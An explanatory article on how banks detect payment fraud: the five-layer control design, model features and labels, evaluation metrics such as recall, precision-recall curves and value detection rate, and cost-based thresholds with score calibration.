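# Fraud-detection models in banking: testing, approval and monitoring in service

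## What does a fraud detector do inside a bank?

Fraud detection in banking is the search for the few payments that a criminal has ordered or has tricked a customer into ordering. Banks, card issuers and payment firms use hand-written rules, machine-learning models (programs that learn from past payments what fraud tends to look like) and staff who phone customers. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, published jointly by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB), states that payment firms across the European Economic Area reported €4.2 billion of fraudulent payments in 2024, 17% more than the year before. This was about 0.002% of all the money moved. Most of the cases were card payments, of which about 17 million out of 111 billion were fraudulent, or about one in 6,500. A detector has to find these without delaying legitimate payments.

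### One payment, five layers

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a card system with five layers of control, modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. Suppose someone types a card number into a shop's website to buy a €400 phone.

The request first goes to a layer called the terminal, which does the conventional security checks. It queries a server at the card's issuer to find out whether the card is active, whether the balance and spending limit allow the purchase, and how many attempts there have been. In a physical shop, a chip card also requires a PIN check. The answer comes back in a few milliseconds, and a request that fails any check goes no further.

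The bank next applies blocking rules, which are if-then statements that refuse a payment outright. Investigators, the bank employees who check suspicious payments, write these by hand. The real rules are confidential, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues made up a realistic one that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. A blocking rule uses only the information in the request, not the customer's history. It has to run fast, and it has to be right nearly every time because each mistake turns away a genuine customer. The card stays usable after a refusal. If no rule fires, the bank authorises the payment and the shop sells the phone.

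The third and fourth layers work after the sale. The third consists of scoring rules, also hand-written, which use the customer's earlier purchases to give the payment a score instead of refusing it. In the paper's example, a payment made less than an hour after one on a different continent scores 0.95. Such rules cover only the tricks that investigators already know, each rule uses only a handful of facts, and two experts will write different ones. The fourth layer is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of fraud from many facts at once, including combinations that no investigator would have thought to write down. Investigators can add a rule when they spot a new trick, but nobody can edit the model by hand, and it changes only when the bank retrains it on newer examples.

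If the phone purchase scores high enough in either of these layers, it may become an alert, a payment that the system passes to an investigator, who is the fifth layer. The investigator opens the case, calls the cardholder and records whether the purchase was genuine. If it was not, the investigator blocks the card and typically checks its other recent payments too. This work is slow, so a team can check only a few alerts a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators might ignore further alerts once too many have turned out to be false.

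### Scoring before or after authorisation

In this design, only the first two layers act before the bank authorises the payment. The Fraud Detection Handbook, an online book that uses the same five-layer scheme, describes the scoring rules and the model as working in "near real-time", soon enough to block the card against further purchases, and the investigators as working offline. The model therefore acts too late to prevent the loss of the €400. Blocking later purchases helps a good deal when a thief uses a stolen card several times in succession, but very little when the fraud is one large bank transfer.

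Many systems now run the model first. At Ant International, a payments group, every card payment triggers a scoring request, and the whole decision must finish within 250 milliseconds (Han, Jiang and colleagues, *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, 2026). Fetching the customer's history typically takes 50 to 60 of those milliseconds, and the model service takes about 47 on average. The case study in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) is a European retail bank with a similar arrangement and a limit of 200 milliseconds. When a cardholder's own bank is unavailable, a Visa service that relies on a machine-learning model approves or declines the payment in the bank's place (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, *TREASURE*, 2025).

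Fraud detectors have to work quickly, so they take shortcuts. Ant's system analyses the links between customers in advance and only looks up the result when a payment arrives. A customer's latest actions may also reach the model too late for it to use. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, tested the effect of such delays at Revolut, an app-based bank. They withheld the most recent events from their model, over a window long enough to cover 99.9% of the delays they had observed. This made little difference to that model. Precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of all frauds that the system catches) each fell by no more than 0.2%.

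### From features to a decision

A payment request contains little more than the merchant, card, amount, date and time. The model works on features, which are quantities the bank computes from the request and the customer's record. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention the customer's average spending per week or month, the number of payments per day and the location of the last purchases. Such features can help distinguish an ordinary €400 phone purchase from one on a card that had never paid more than €60 before that day and had already bought three other phones that morning.

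The European bank's model uses 87 features in four groups:

- the payment's own details, such as amount, currency and type of merchant
- the distance between the payment and the cardholder's home region, and whether it crosses a border
- the device, and the method by which the customer proved their identity
- the number and total of payments over the past hour, day and week, set against that cardholder's usual pattern

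Stable facts about a customer can matter as much as the recent pattern of events. Ostroukhov and colleagues compared two versions of their smallest model, one given only the stream of events and one also given a customer profile, which included the balance band, subscription plan and date of the first top-up. In relative terms, adding the profile raised recall on fraud by 85.6% and precision by 46.8%.

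The model uses the features to compute a fraud score, a number that expresses how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank approves payments that score below a threshold and either blocks the rest or holds them for review. The European bank chooses between blocking and holding according to how confident the model is and how much money is at stake. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written by staff at the travel site Booking.com, adds a milder action, asking the user for extra verification. When a score is very high, some recent systems text the cardholder directly instead of sending the payment to an investigator. The Fraud Detection Handbook advises caution with this approach to avoid damaging the customer's trust.

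The number of cases that staff can handle goes a long way towards fixing the threshold for review. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues put this formally. Take all the payments *T* that the bank authorised on day *t*, rank them by score, and let *k* be the largest number of alerts that investigators can check. The day's alerts are then

*A*ₜ = { *x* ∈ *T*ₜ : rank(*x*) ≤ *k* }

that is, the *k* riskiest payments, and the threshold is in effect the score of the last one to make the list. Real systems raise alerts while payments are still coming in, as the authors concede, so a bank has to set the threshold beforehand from the scores it expects.

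Ant works with a similar limit and intervenes in 0.5% of payments. At the European bank, which handles about 4.2 million card payments a day, the same limit would allow 21,000 interventions a day. The bank eventually confirms 0.08% of its payments, or about 3,400 a day, as fraud. Even if the model caught every fraud, at least five in six interventions would affect genuine customers.

The model's recommendation is not final. Rules and the model can recommend different actions for the same payment, and Tax and colleagues treat combining these recommendations into one decision as a separate practical problem.

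### Fraud that the customer authorises

The phone purchase was an unauthorised fraud: someone other than the customer made the payment. Stolen cards and card numbers belong here, and so does account takeover, in which a criminal gets into the customer's account and pays from it. In an authorised fraud, or scam, the customer makes the payment personally, because a criminal has posed as the bank, a supplier or a new partner. (The word has two uses that are easy to confuse. A bank authorises a payment when it lets it through; a fraud counts as authorised when the customer gave the order.)

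Cards and bank transfers attract different kinds of fraud. The EBA and ECB found that fraudsters issued the payment order themselves in around nine-tenths of European card fraud by value in 2024, while manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers, up from 65% in 2023. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, and the average fraudulent transfer was €2,155. In the UK, authorised fraud, in which the payer is tricked into making the payment, now causes almost as much loss as unauthorised fraud. In the first half of 2026, losses from authorised fraud rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to figures from the banks' trade body, UK Finance, reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

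Scams are harder to detect in payment data, and the European bank's list of features makes it fairly clear why. A thief with a stolen card number tends to change several of those features at once, since the device is new, the location is wrong and the spending speeds up. A scam victim logs in on their own phone, from home, and passes every identity check, so all the features that describe the payer look normal. The only warning signs left are an unfamiliar payee and perhaps a large amount, which are also typical of buying a car or paying a builder. Better evidence may lie in the receiving account. Han and colleagues make the general point that a customer's history can look ordinary even when a device or network location carries high risk. However, the payer's bank may know little about an account held elsewhere.

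Stronger identity checks do not fully protect customers from being tricked into making payments. EU rules require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, typically a second proof of identity such as a code or a fingerprint. Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) calls it effective against the fraud it was designed for, but says that manipulation of payers will need new approaches. Transfers with strong authentication had higher fraud rates than those without it, probably because banks apply it to riskier transfers. An investigator's phone call is also less useful for detecting these scams than for detecting card theft, because the victim will truthfully say they made the payment.

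### Where the labels come from

A fraud-detection model learns from past payments labelled as fraud or genuine. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe three sources of these labels. Investigators provide the most recent ones. When they check an alert, they label the payment and usually the card's other recent payments too, but these labels cover only a small fraction of the traffic. Customers provide more labels by disputing payments, but these take longer to arrive because customers may not read their statements promptly and the paperwork takes time. The bank records all other payments as genuine if no one disputes them within a certain time, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues illustrate with a month.

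The great majority of payments labelled "genuine" have that label only because nobody complained. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model*, point out that some of these payments are frauds that will be discovered much later or never. "Fraud" labels are therefore more reliable than "genuine" ones, and a model trained on both learns from their errors too.

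Tax and colleagues note that when a system blocks a payment automatically, it cuts off the label that would otherwise have arrived from outside. Customers do not dispute payments that never went through, so the bank does not find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent unless someone investigates.

### Kinds of model

Gradient-boosted trees remain a standard choice, at the European bank and in one of Ant's systems. The method builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it, and it suits tables of ready-made features. Sequence models take the customer's payments in order, much as a language model takes words, and so depend less on hand-designed features. Graph models represent customers, cards or devices as points with links between them, so an account that seems harmless on its own can look suspicious because of its neighbours. Firms pre-train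 the newest systems on very large sets of payment histories without fraud labels, then adapt them to fraud with the labels they have. Revolut's PRAGMA learned by filling in blanks in 24 billion events from 26 million customer records. Visa's TREASURE learned to predict each card's next transaction. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on cash-flow forecasting, puts TREASURE's training data at six billion card transactions and lists similar work at the Brazilian bank Nubank and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace.

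Pre-training helps most where labels are scarce. Ant's Hong Kong business had only 732 examples of bad payments to train on. A pre-trained model using a tenth of the labels caught 27.75% of the bad payments in the test data within the 0.5% budget, while the same design without pre-training caught 10.41% using all the labels. Revolut's largest model improved fraud recall by 64.7% and precision by 16.7% over the bank's earlier specialised model, but Ostroukhov and colleagues publish only relative figures, for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how well the earlier model performed. Han and colleagues report that, on live card payments in June and July 2026, the riskiest 0.5% by the boosted trees' scores contained 7.4% of the payments that later proved bad, compared with 29.8% for the new model, which combines sequences, tables and graphs.

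## How are missed frauds counted?

Once a payment has both a decision and a label, it falls into one of four groups. A fraud that the system flags is a true positive (TP), and a fraud that it lets through is a false negative (FN), or missed fraud. A genuine payment that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a genuine payment that it lets through is a true negative (TN). A table of the four counts is a confusion matrix. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* chapter derives the usual measures from it:

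- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of frauds caught
- false-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall, the share of frauds missed
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of genuine payments flagged
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all payments, the share of decisions that are right

### A million payments

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and its model has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

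| | Fraud | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,990 | 6,590 |
| Let through | 400 | 993,010 | 993,410 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model misses 400 frauds. It flags only one genuine payment in 200, but there are so many genuine payments that false alarms outnumber the frauds it catches by about three to one. Precision is 1,600 / 6,590, or about 24%.

A model that catches 1,600 frauds but raises 4,990 false alarms has an accuracy of 99.46%. A system that flags nothing scores higher, at 99.8%, because it gets every genuine payment right and accuracy gives a missed fraud and a false alarm the same weight. The Handbook's example has ten payments, two of them fraudulent. With a threshold that no payment exceeds, the model misses both frauds, while a threshold low enough to catch both produces two false alarms. Both thresholds produce two errors, so accuracy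 is 80% in either case.

Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how common fraud is. If *π* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

With *R* at 80% and *F* at 0.5%, precision is 24% when one payment in 500 is fraudulent, as above. It falls to 2.4% when the fraud rate is one in 6,500, roughly the rate for European cards. It rises to 85% when the rate is 3.5%, as in IEEE-CIS, a public set of online card payments that researchers use heavily. A bank therefore cannot expect the same precision on its own payments as a research paper reports, even if the model separates fraud from genuine payments equally well on both.

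A model with high precision can also miss many frauds. One model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) had a threshold chosen to keep the false-positive rate near 0.15%. It caught 1,141 frauds and raised 190 false alarms, for a precision of 85.7%, but it missed 2,923 frauds, so its recall was 28.1%. Researchers often combine the two figures into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Here F1 is 0.42, which doesn't by itself show whether false alarms or missed frauds are more common. The count of missed frauds includes any that the method discarded at its intermediate steps. Leaving them out would have shrunk the denominator and inflated the recall.

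"Genuine" labels are unreliable, which limits all these counts. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues have much less confidence in the numbers of true negatives and false positives than in those of true positives and false negatives. A fraud that the model missed and nobody reported counts as a true negative, so measured recall tends to be too high.

### Why the ROC curve flatters

Each threshold gives a different confusion matrix. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers usually draw the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain. A perfect model has an AUC of 1 and random scoring gives 0.5.

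The horizontal axis, which shows the false-positive rate, makes large differences in false alarms look small. The model in the example sits at 0.5%, close to the left edge, where good models should be. A worse model that needs a false-positive rate of 1% to reach the same recall would sit half a percentage point to the right, a barely visible shift. Yet it would raise twice as many false alarms (9,980), and its precision would be 14% instead of 24%. Most of the area under the curve also comes from thresholds that no bank could use. At a false-positive rate of 10%, investigators would face 99,800 false alarms.

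*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, shows that models with similar AUCs can differ in how much of the victims' money they catch. A model without any features based on the amount had an AUC of 0.994. About 5.8% of its alerts on victims' transfers were right, and it caught about 66% of the victims' money within the alert budget. Another version kept the amounts but lacked statistics from DICT, the account directory of Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix. Its AUC was 0.992, but its precision was 2.8% and it caught 43% of the money. The study therefore compares sets of features by precision, recall at the alert budget and losses rather than AUC.

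A model with a higher AUC can even give investigators less accurate alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested several models on 54 million European online card payments from 2014 and 2015, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day. One model, which no bank could build in practice, was trained on correct labels for every payment of the past week. It had the best AUC, 0.96, and an average daily precision of 63%, meaning that 63% of its alerts were fraudulent. A model that gave extra weight to investigators' recent verdicts had an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 77%. A third, trained on those verdicts alone, had the worst AUC, 0.87, but a precision of 73%. It could distinguish suspicious payments from very suspicious ones but ranked ordinary payments badly, which hardly matters in practice because investigators never see those payments.

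### What the precision-recall curve shows instead

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds. Neither quantity includes true negatives, so correctly classifying the many easy genuine payments doesn't improve the curve. Random scoring produces a flat line at the fraud rate, which is 0.2% in the example. The area under the curve, which researchers usually compute as average precision, is therefore 0.002 for random scoring, compared with 0.5 for the ROC curve. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* chapter recommends the precision-recall curve over the ROC curve for fraud.

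On real card payments, the two curves can rank models differently. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* chapter, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, did better than a single tree only two levels deep on the ROC curve but worse on average precision. The Handbook attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the forest had learned chance patterns in the training data. XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, reached an AUC of 0.899. The ROC curves looked much like those for simulated payments, but average precision was far lower for every model because real fraud was rarer and harder to detect.

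The usual argument for the precision-recall curve, that it suits rare events, is nonetheless weaker than it looks. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both areas in a common form. Pick a fraud at random and set the threshold *t* at its score. Then

area under ROC = 1 − E[ FPR(*t*) ]

area under precision-recall = 1 − (1 − *π*) E[ FPR(*t*) / P(score > *t*) ]

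where E is the average over frauds and FPR(*t*) the false-positive rate at that threshold. The only difference that depends on the model is the division by P(score > *t*), the share of all payments scoring above the fraud. Near the top of the ranking this share is tiny, so a genuine payment that outranks a fraud there costs a great deal. Correcting one such mistake, by swapping a fraud with the genuine payment just above it, raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. It raises the precision-recall area more, the higher the pair stands.

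The choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area depends on which mistakes matter and has little to do with how rare fraud is. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are costly and only the top of the list gets reviewed. Fraud detection fits both descriptions, since a missed fraud usually costs more than a phone call. But a bank with a fixed number of investigators has good reason to look at the precision-recall curve, because swapping the payments ranked 300,000th and 300,001st would change nothing it does.

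The precision-recall area has two drawbacks. McDermott and colleagues prove that, when one group has far fewer positives than another, the area favours improvements in the group with more. A bank that used it to choose a single model for shop and internet payments might therefore neglect the channel with less fraud. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that the precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate when the sample is small and positives are rare, as is usual in fraud tests.

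### Counting within a day's alerts

A bank that knows how many cases it can check can use precision at *k*, the share of the top *k* payments on the day's list that are fraudulent. It does not need an average over all thresholds. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer card precision, the share of the *k* cards checked that turn out to be fraudulent, because investigators check a whole card at a time. Several frauds on one card then count as a single success.

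Both measures vary with the amount of fraud. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* chapter works through a simulated week with *k* = 100. On the first day there were 55 frauds, so even a perfect model could not have scored above 55% for precision. The model's 100 alerts caught 26 of them. On the last day they caught 19 of 41. Precision had fallen by more than a quarter, which might alarm a manager, but it fell because there was less fraud to find. Recall had barely changed, from 47% to 46%.

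Dal Pozzolo and colleagues correct for this by dividing card precision by the highest value possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones, card precision is 0.4, the highest possible value is 0.5 and the normalised figure is 0.8. When there are fewer fraudulent cards than checks, the normalised figure equals recall by card, here 40 out of 50. Like recall, it depends on the total number of fraudulent cards, which nobody knows until customers have had time to complain. They therefore suggest plain card precision for monitoring a live system and the normalised version for tests on past data.

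On a busy system, the ceiling applies to recall instead. The Handbook's real data has around 400,000 payments a day and 200 to 350 fraudulent cards left to find. With 100 checks, a perfect model would catch 29% to 50% of those cards. The two-question tree found about ten a day.

To count only the frauds left to find, the Handbook first removes those on cards that the bank already knew were compromised, because it would have blocked those cards. In the simulated week, this cut the daily number of frauds from 74–91 to 41–60. Keeping them in would credit the model with finding frauds that the bank would already have stopped.

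### Counting money

None of these measures distinguishes a missed €5 purchase from a missed €5,000 transfer. The value detection rate does, because it is the share of all fraudulent money that the system flags. *Value Detection Rate* (2023), by Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore, who worked at the bank JPMorgan, describes it as a well-known industry measure that academic work had neglected. Flagging every payment would give a perfect rate, so the paper fixes the share of payments that the bank may inspect, say 1%, and measures how much of the fraudulent money is in those payments.

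If every payment counts as one unit of money, the value detection rate becomes what Dervovic and colleagues call the total detection rate, which is recall at a fixed inspection share. Ant used a measure of this kind to compare models on the riskiest 0.5% of its card payments. The total detection rate differs from precision at *k*, although Dervovic and colleagues call the two identical when *k* equals the inspection share times the number of payments. Suppose a bank inspects 5,000 of the million payments and finds 1,400 of the 2,000 frauds. Recall is 1,400 / 2,000, or 70%, and precision at *k* is 1,400 / 5,000, or 28%. Both rise with the number of frauds on the list, so they rank models in the same order on the same data, but a bank that mistook one for the other would badly misjudge how much fraud it was missing.

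Their main experiment compared ranking payments for inspection by the model's score with ranking them by score times amount, an estimate of the money at risk. Under the second rule, a €5,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud (€500 at risk) goes ahead of a €200 payment with a 90% chance (€180). They trained XGBoost with its default settings on two public datasets, IEEE-CIS and a set of European card payments, then applied thresholds from the training data to test data. Ranking by score times amount captured more fraudulent money at every inspection share on IEEE-CIS, and over a wide range of shares on the European cards. They published the results as graphs, without a table of the gains.

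It would be surprising if sorting by expected money did not capture more money. The more useful question is what else changes, and Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, supplies figures for IEEE-CIS:

| Within the top 1% of payments | Ranked by score | Ranked by score × amount |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent money caught | 18.8% | 38.4% |
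| Share of flagged money that was fraudulent | 89% | 33% |

Multiplying the score by the payment amount doubled the money caught, but average precision over the whole ranking fell from 0.548 to 0.307, and most of the money held up now belonged to genuine customers. Multiplying by the square root of the amount instead kept much of the gain, catching 33.5% of the money with an average precision of 0.457. On Sparkov, a synthetic dataset, ranking by score alone already caught 99.0% of the money, so reweighting could add almost nothing. Wu also cautions that XGBoost's scores are not calibrated (if they were, about 10% of payments scored 10% would be fraud), so score times amount can rank payments but does not give a true expected loss.

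### One model, three recalls

Wu's test set also shows how far recall by value can differ from recall by number. It holds 118,108 payments, of which 4,064 are frauds. The top 1% is about 1,181 payments, so recall by number could not exceed 29% even if all of them were frauds. The reweighted list still caught 38.4% of the fraud by value.

A made-up case with four stolen cards separates all three ways of counting:

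| Card | Fraudulent payments | Amount of each | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | €40 | 6 |
| B | 1 | €1,500 | 0 |
| C | 1 | €120 | 0 |
| D | 1 | €100 | 1 |

The model catches seven of the ten fraudulent payments, so recall by payment is 70%. It catches at least one payment on two of the four cards, so recall by card is 50%. It catches €340 of the €2,000, so the value detection rate is 17%. All three figures are correct, but catching repeated small frauds on one card raises recall by payment, and missing a single large fraud sharply lowers the value detection rate.

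Real systems show the same gap between payments and cards. One model by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had a precision of 77% when measured by payment but 37% when measured by card, because many of its correct alerts concerned the same few cards.

National statistics also mix units. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts the unauthorised fraud that the industry prevented in 2025 at £1.68 billion, or 70p in every £1 attempted. This detection rate is measured by value and covers the whole defence, including rules, identity checks and staff, so it cannot serve as a benchmark for a model. The report's case numbers count each defrauded card or account once, and only if money was lost, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of attempts that banks stopped by number rather than value.

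Fraud losses and case numbers do not always move together. In 2025, UK losses from unauthorised fraud fell 5% to £703.4 million while cases rose, Payment Expert (2026) reported. In the first half of 2026, incidents fell 17% to 1.64 million, according to Business Quarter, but losses fell only 2%. The average loss per incident therefore rose by about 18%. A bank that tracked only its number of missed frauds would have seen a marked improvement, although the money lost hardly changed.

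### How exact is a recall figure?

A recall of 80% measured on 400 frauds is an estimate, and another 400 frauds from the same period would give a slightly different one. If the frauds are independent of each other, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √( *R*(1 − *R*) / *n* )

where *n* is the number of frauds. For *R* = 0.8 and *n* = 400 this comes to 3.9 percentage points, so the true recall plausibly lies anywhere from 76% to 84%. With 2,000 frauds the margin is 1.8 points. Halving it takes four times as many frauds.

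Adding genuine payments does not make an estimate of recall more precise. A bank needs 200,000 payments to collect 400 frauds if one payment in 500 is fraudulent, and 2.6 million if the rate is one in 6,500. If the bank splits those frauds by type or channel, some groups will soon contain only a few dozen. Comparing models is harder still, because two models tested on separate sets of 400 frauds would need recalls about 5.5 percentage points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing both on the same frauds makes the comparison more precise, because only the frauds on which they disagree affect the difference.

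Even a large test set can contain few confirmed positives. A money-laundering study, *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), used test data with 303,129 payments, of which 44 were confirmed positives. The best model found 40 of the 44, a recall of 91%, but a standard formula for small samples gives a range of about 79% to 96%. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

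Frauds are also not independent. A thief who gets one payment past the model will often get the next one past it too. If 400 frauds came in pairs on 200 cards, and the model always caught or missed both, the test would contain only 200 separate pieces of evidence and the margin would be 5.5 points instead of 3.9. Both *KONTOGRAPH* and Wu deal with this by resampling whole days. This method draws days at random from the test period, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before, then recomputes the measure. It repeats this many times (1,000 in Wu), and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Payments from the same day stay together, so the interval accounts for their similarity. Drawing payments singly would make it too narrow.

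Value detection rates are less stable than recall by number, because a few large frauds can dominate the total. In the four-card example, catching card B's single payment would raise recall by payment from 70% to 80%, but the value detection rate from 17% to 92%. Dervovic and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true rate as the test set grows. To see how quickly, they drew 20 samples at each of many sizes, from 5,000 payments upwards. The spread shrank with sample size, but partly because they drew the samples from one fixed dataset, and samples nearly as large as the dataset must be nearly identical. The spread between different months at a real bank could be much wider.

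## How many missed frauds should a bank accept?

A bank has to accept some missed frauds, because it could be sure of catching every fraud only by stopping every payment. Lowering the threshold for stopping a payment catches more fraud but also stops more genuine customers, and at some point the extra false alarms cost more than the bank saves by catching the extra fraud. That point depends on the probability of fraud, the cost of a false alarm and the loss from a missed fraud.

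### A threshold for each payment

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *c* the cost of stopping a genuine payment and *L* the loss from a missed fraud. Stopping the payment has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because it does harm only if the payment is genuine. Letting it through has an expected cost of *pL*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*c* < *pL*, that is, when *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

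If *c* is €10, the threshold is about 2% for a €500 loss and 33% for a €20 loss.

If 100 payments of €500 each have a 5% chance of fraud, letting them through would lose the bank €2,500 on average. Stopping them would affect 95 genuine customers at a cost of €10 each, or €950 in total. The bank should therefore stop them all, even though 19 out of 20 are genuine. If 100 payments of €20 each have a 20% chance of fraud, stopping them would cost €800 and save €400, so the bank should let them through and expect to miss 20 frauds.

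Other cost assumptions give slightly different thresholds. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, assign the same fixed cost *c* to every alert, because the bank has to contact the customer whether or not the alert is right. Their threshold is *c*/*A*, where *A* is the payment amount. For €500 this is still 2%, but for €20 it is 50% instead of 33%, and a payment below €10 is never worth checking.

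The cost of a false alarm may also grow with the payment. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a card example in which annoying a genuine customer costs $20, refusing a fraud is worth $20 (it may prevent further fraud or lead to an arrest) and approving a genuine payment earns 2% of its amount. These figures put the threshold at 5.5% for a $500 payment. The threshold falls as payments get larger, but never below about 2%, because refusing a larger genuine payment also loses more income. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For instance, a bank that counts the lost 2% as a cost of refusing a payment would be double-counting if it also counted the 2% as income from approving one.

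Banks have to guess at both *c* and *L*. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues include false alerts and spending on prevention in the total cost of fraud, and cite an industry survey in which manual review made up a quarter of that cost. They also note that the loss can exceed the amount of one payment, as when a thief makes several small purchases until the card reaches its limit. The Fraud Detection Handbook describes the cost structure as complex, "if not impossible, to determine". When *L* is much larger than *c*, the threshold is almost proportional to *c*, so errors in *c* matter. If the true cost of a false alarm is €40 instead of €10, the threshold for a €500 loss should be 7.4%, not 2%.

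### Why the scores must be calibrated

The cost rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities of fraud. A model can rank payments perfectly and still give most of them scores ten times too high, and the bank will then stop far too many payments.

A common way of training fraud models causes this error. Because fraud is rare, developers often train the model on a sample in which fraud is overrepresented. They may discard genuine payments at random (undersampling), duplicate frauds (oversampling) or create artificial frauds whose values lie between those of real ones, as the popular SMOTE method does. The model then greatly overestimates how common fraud is.

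For undersampling, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, work out the size of the distortion. If the sample keeps every fraud but only a share *β* of genuine payments, a payment whose true probability of fraud is *p* should score

*p*ₛ = *p* / (*p* + *β*(1 − *p*))

and the bank can recover the true probability with

*p* = *βp*ₛ / (1 − *p*ₛ + *βp*ₛ)

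The bank with a million payments and 2,000 frauds would keep 2,000 of its 998,000 genuine payments to get a balanced sample, so *β* is about 0.002. A payment with a true fraud probability of 1% would then score 83%, and one of average risk (0.2%) would score 50%. If the bank applied its 2% threshold to these scores, it would stop €500 payments with a true fraud probability of only one in 25,000.

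This distortion does not change the order of the scores, so a bank that only checks the highest-scoring payments can ignore it. It can, however, change the order when a bank ranks payments by score times amount. A €200 payment with a 40% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €80, and a €5,000 payment with a 1% chance has an expected loss of €50, so the €200 payment should rank first. The uncorrected scores are nearly 100% and 83%, which give about €200 and €4,150 and wrongly put the €5,000 payment far ahead.

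Elkan advised training on the data as they are and accounting for costs when setting the threshold. Later evidence mostly supports this. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* (Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and Aouada, 2014) found that for cost-based decisions on card fraud, training on the full dataset gave significantly better results than undersampling. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey with its own tests on 110 datasets, compared SMOTE with no resampling. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the comparisons on a measure that depends on the threshold, but in only 34.3% on the area under the precision-recall curve. For random forests and boosted trees, adjusting the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on the threshold-dependent measure. Much of SMOTE's apparent benefit therefore comes from moving the threshold, which a bank can do without distorting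 the probabilities. Researchers could easily overlook the distortion, since none of the 71 empirical studies in the survey reported a measure of calibration.

Some resampling methods do more harm than others. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies on five public datasets, none of them about fraud. The gap was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On the dataset with the rarest positives, where one example in 71 was positive, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because it left only about 50 training examples. These figures may not apply to banks, where fraud is far rarer and training sets are far larger.

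Developers can also repair the scores after training. They take payments that the model has not seen, with fraud at its natural rate, and fit a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls. In Liu's tests, Platt scaling cut the gap for SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. The undersampling formula did not repair SMOTE's scores, because artificial frauds change the characteristics of fraud in the training data as well as its frequency. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that Platt scaling may be suitable after undersampling if it would have worked on the same model trained on all the data, but they advise against using it without checking.

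### Lowest cost or a fixed number of checks

The cost rule assumes that the bank can act on every payment above the threshold, but investigators may not have time to. In Hand (2007), in *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud*, a talk whose ideas appeared in a journal article by Hand and colleagues the following year, the statistician David Hand proposed a different criterion for each situation. The first is total cost, which he scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

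*T*₁ = (TP + FP + *k*·FN) / (*k*(TP + FN) + FP + TN)

Each alert costs one unit, and each missed fraud costs *k* units. The first criterion divides a model's total cost by the cost of getting every payment wrong. The second criterion, *T*₂, applies when the bank can carry out only *C* investigations. The best model by this criterion is the one that misses the fewest frauds with exactly *C* alerts.

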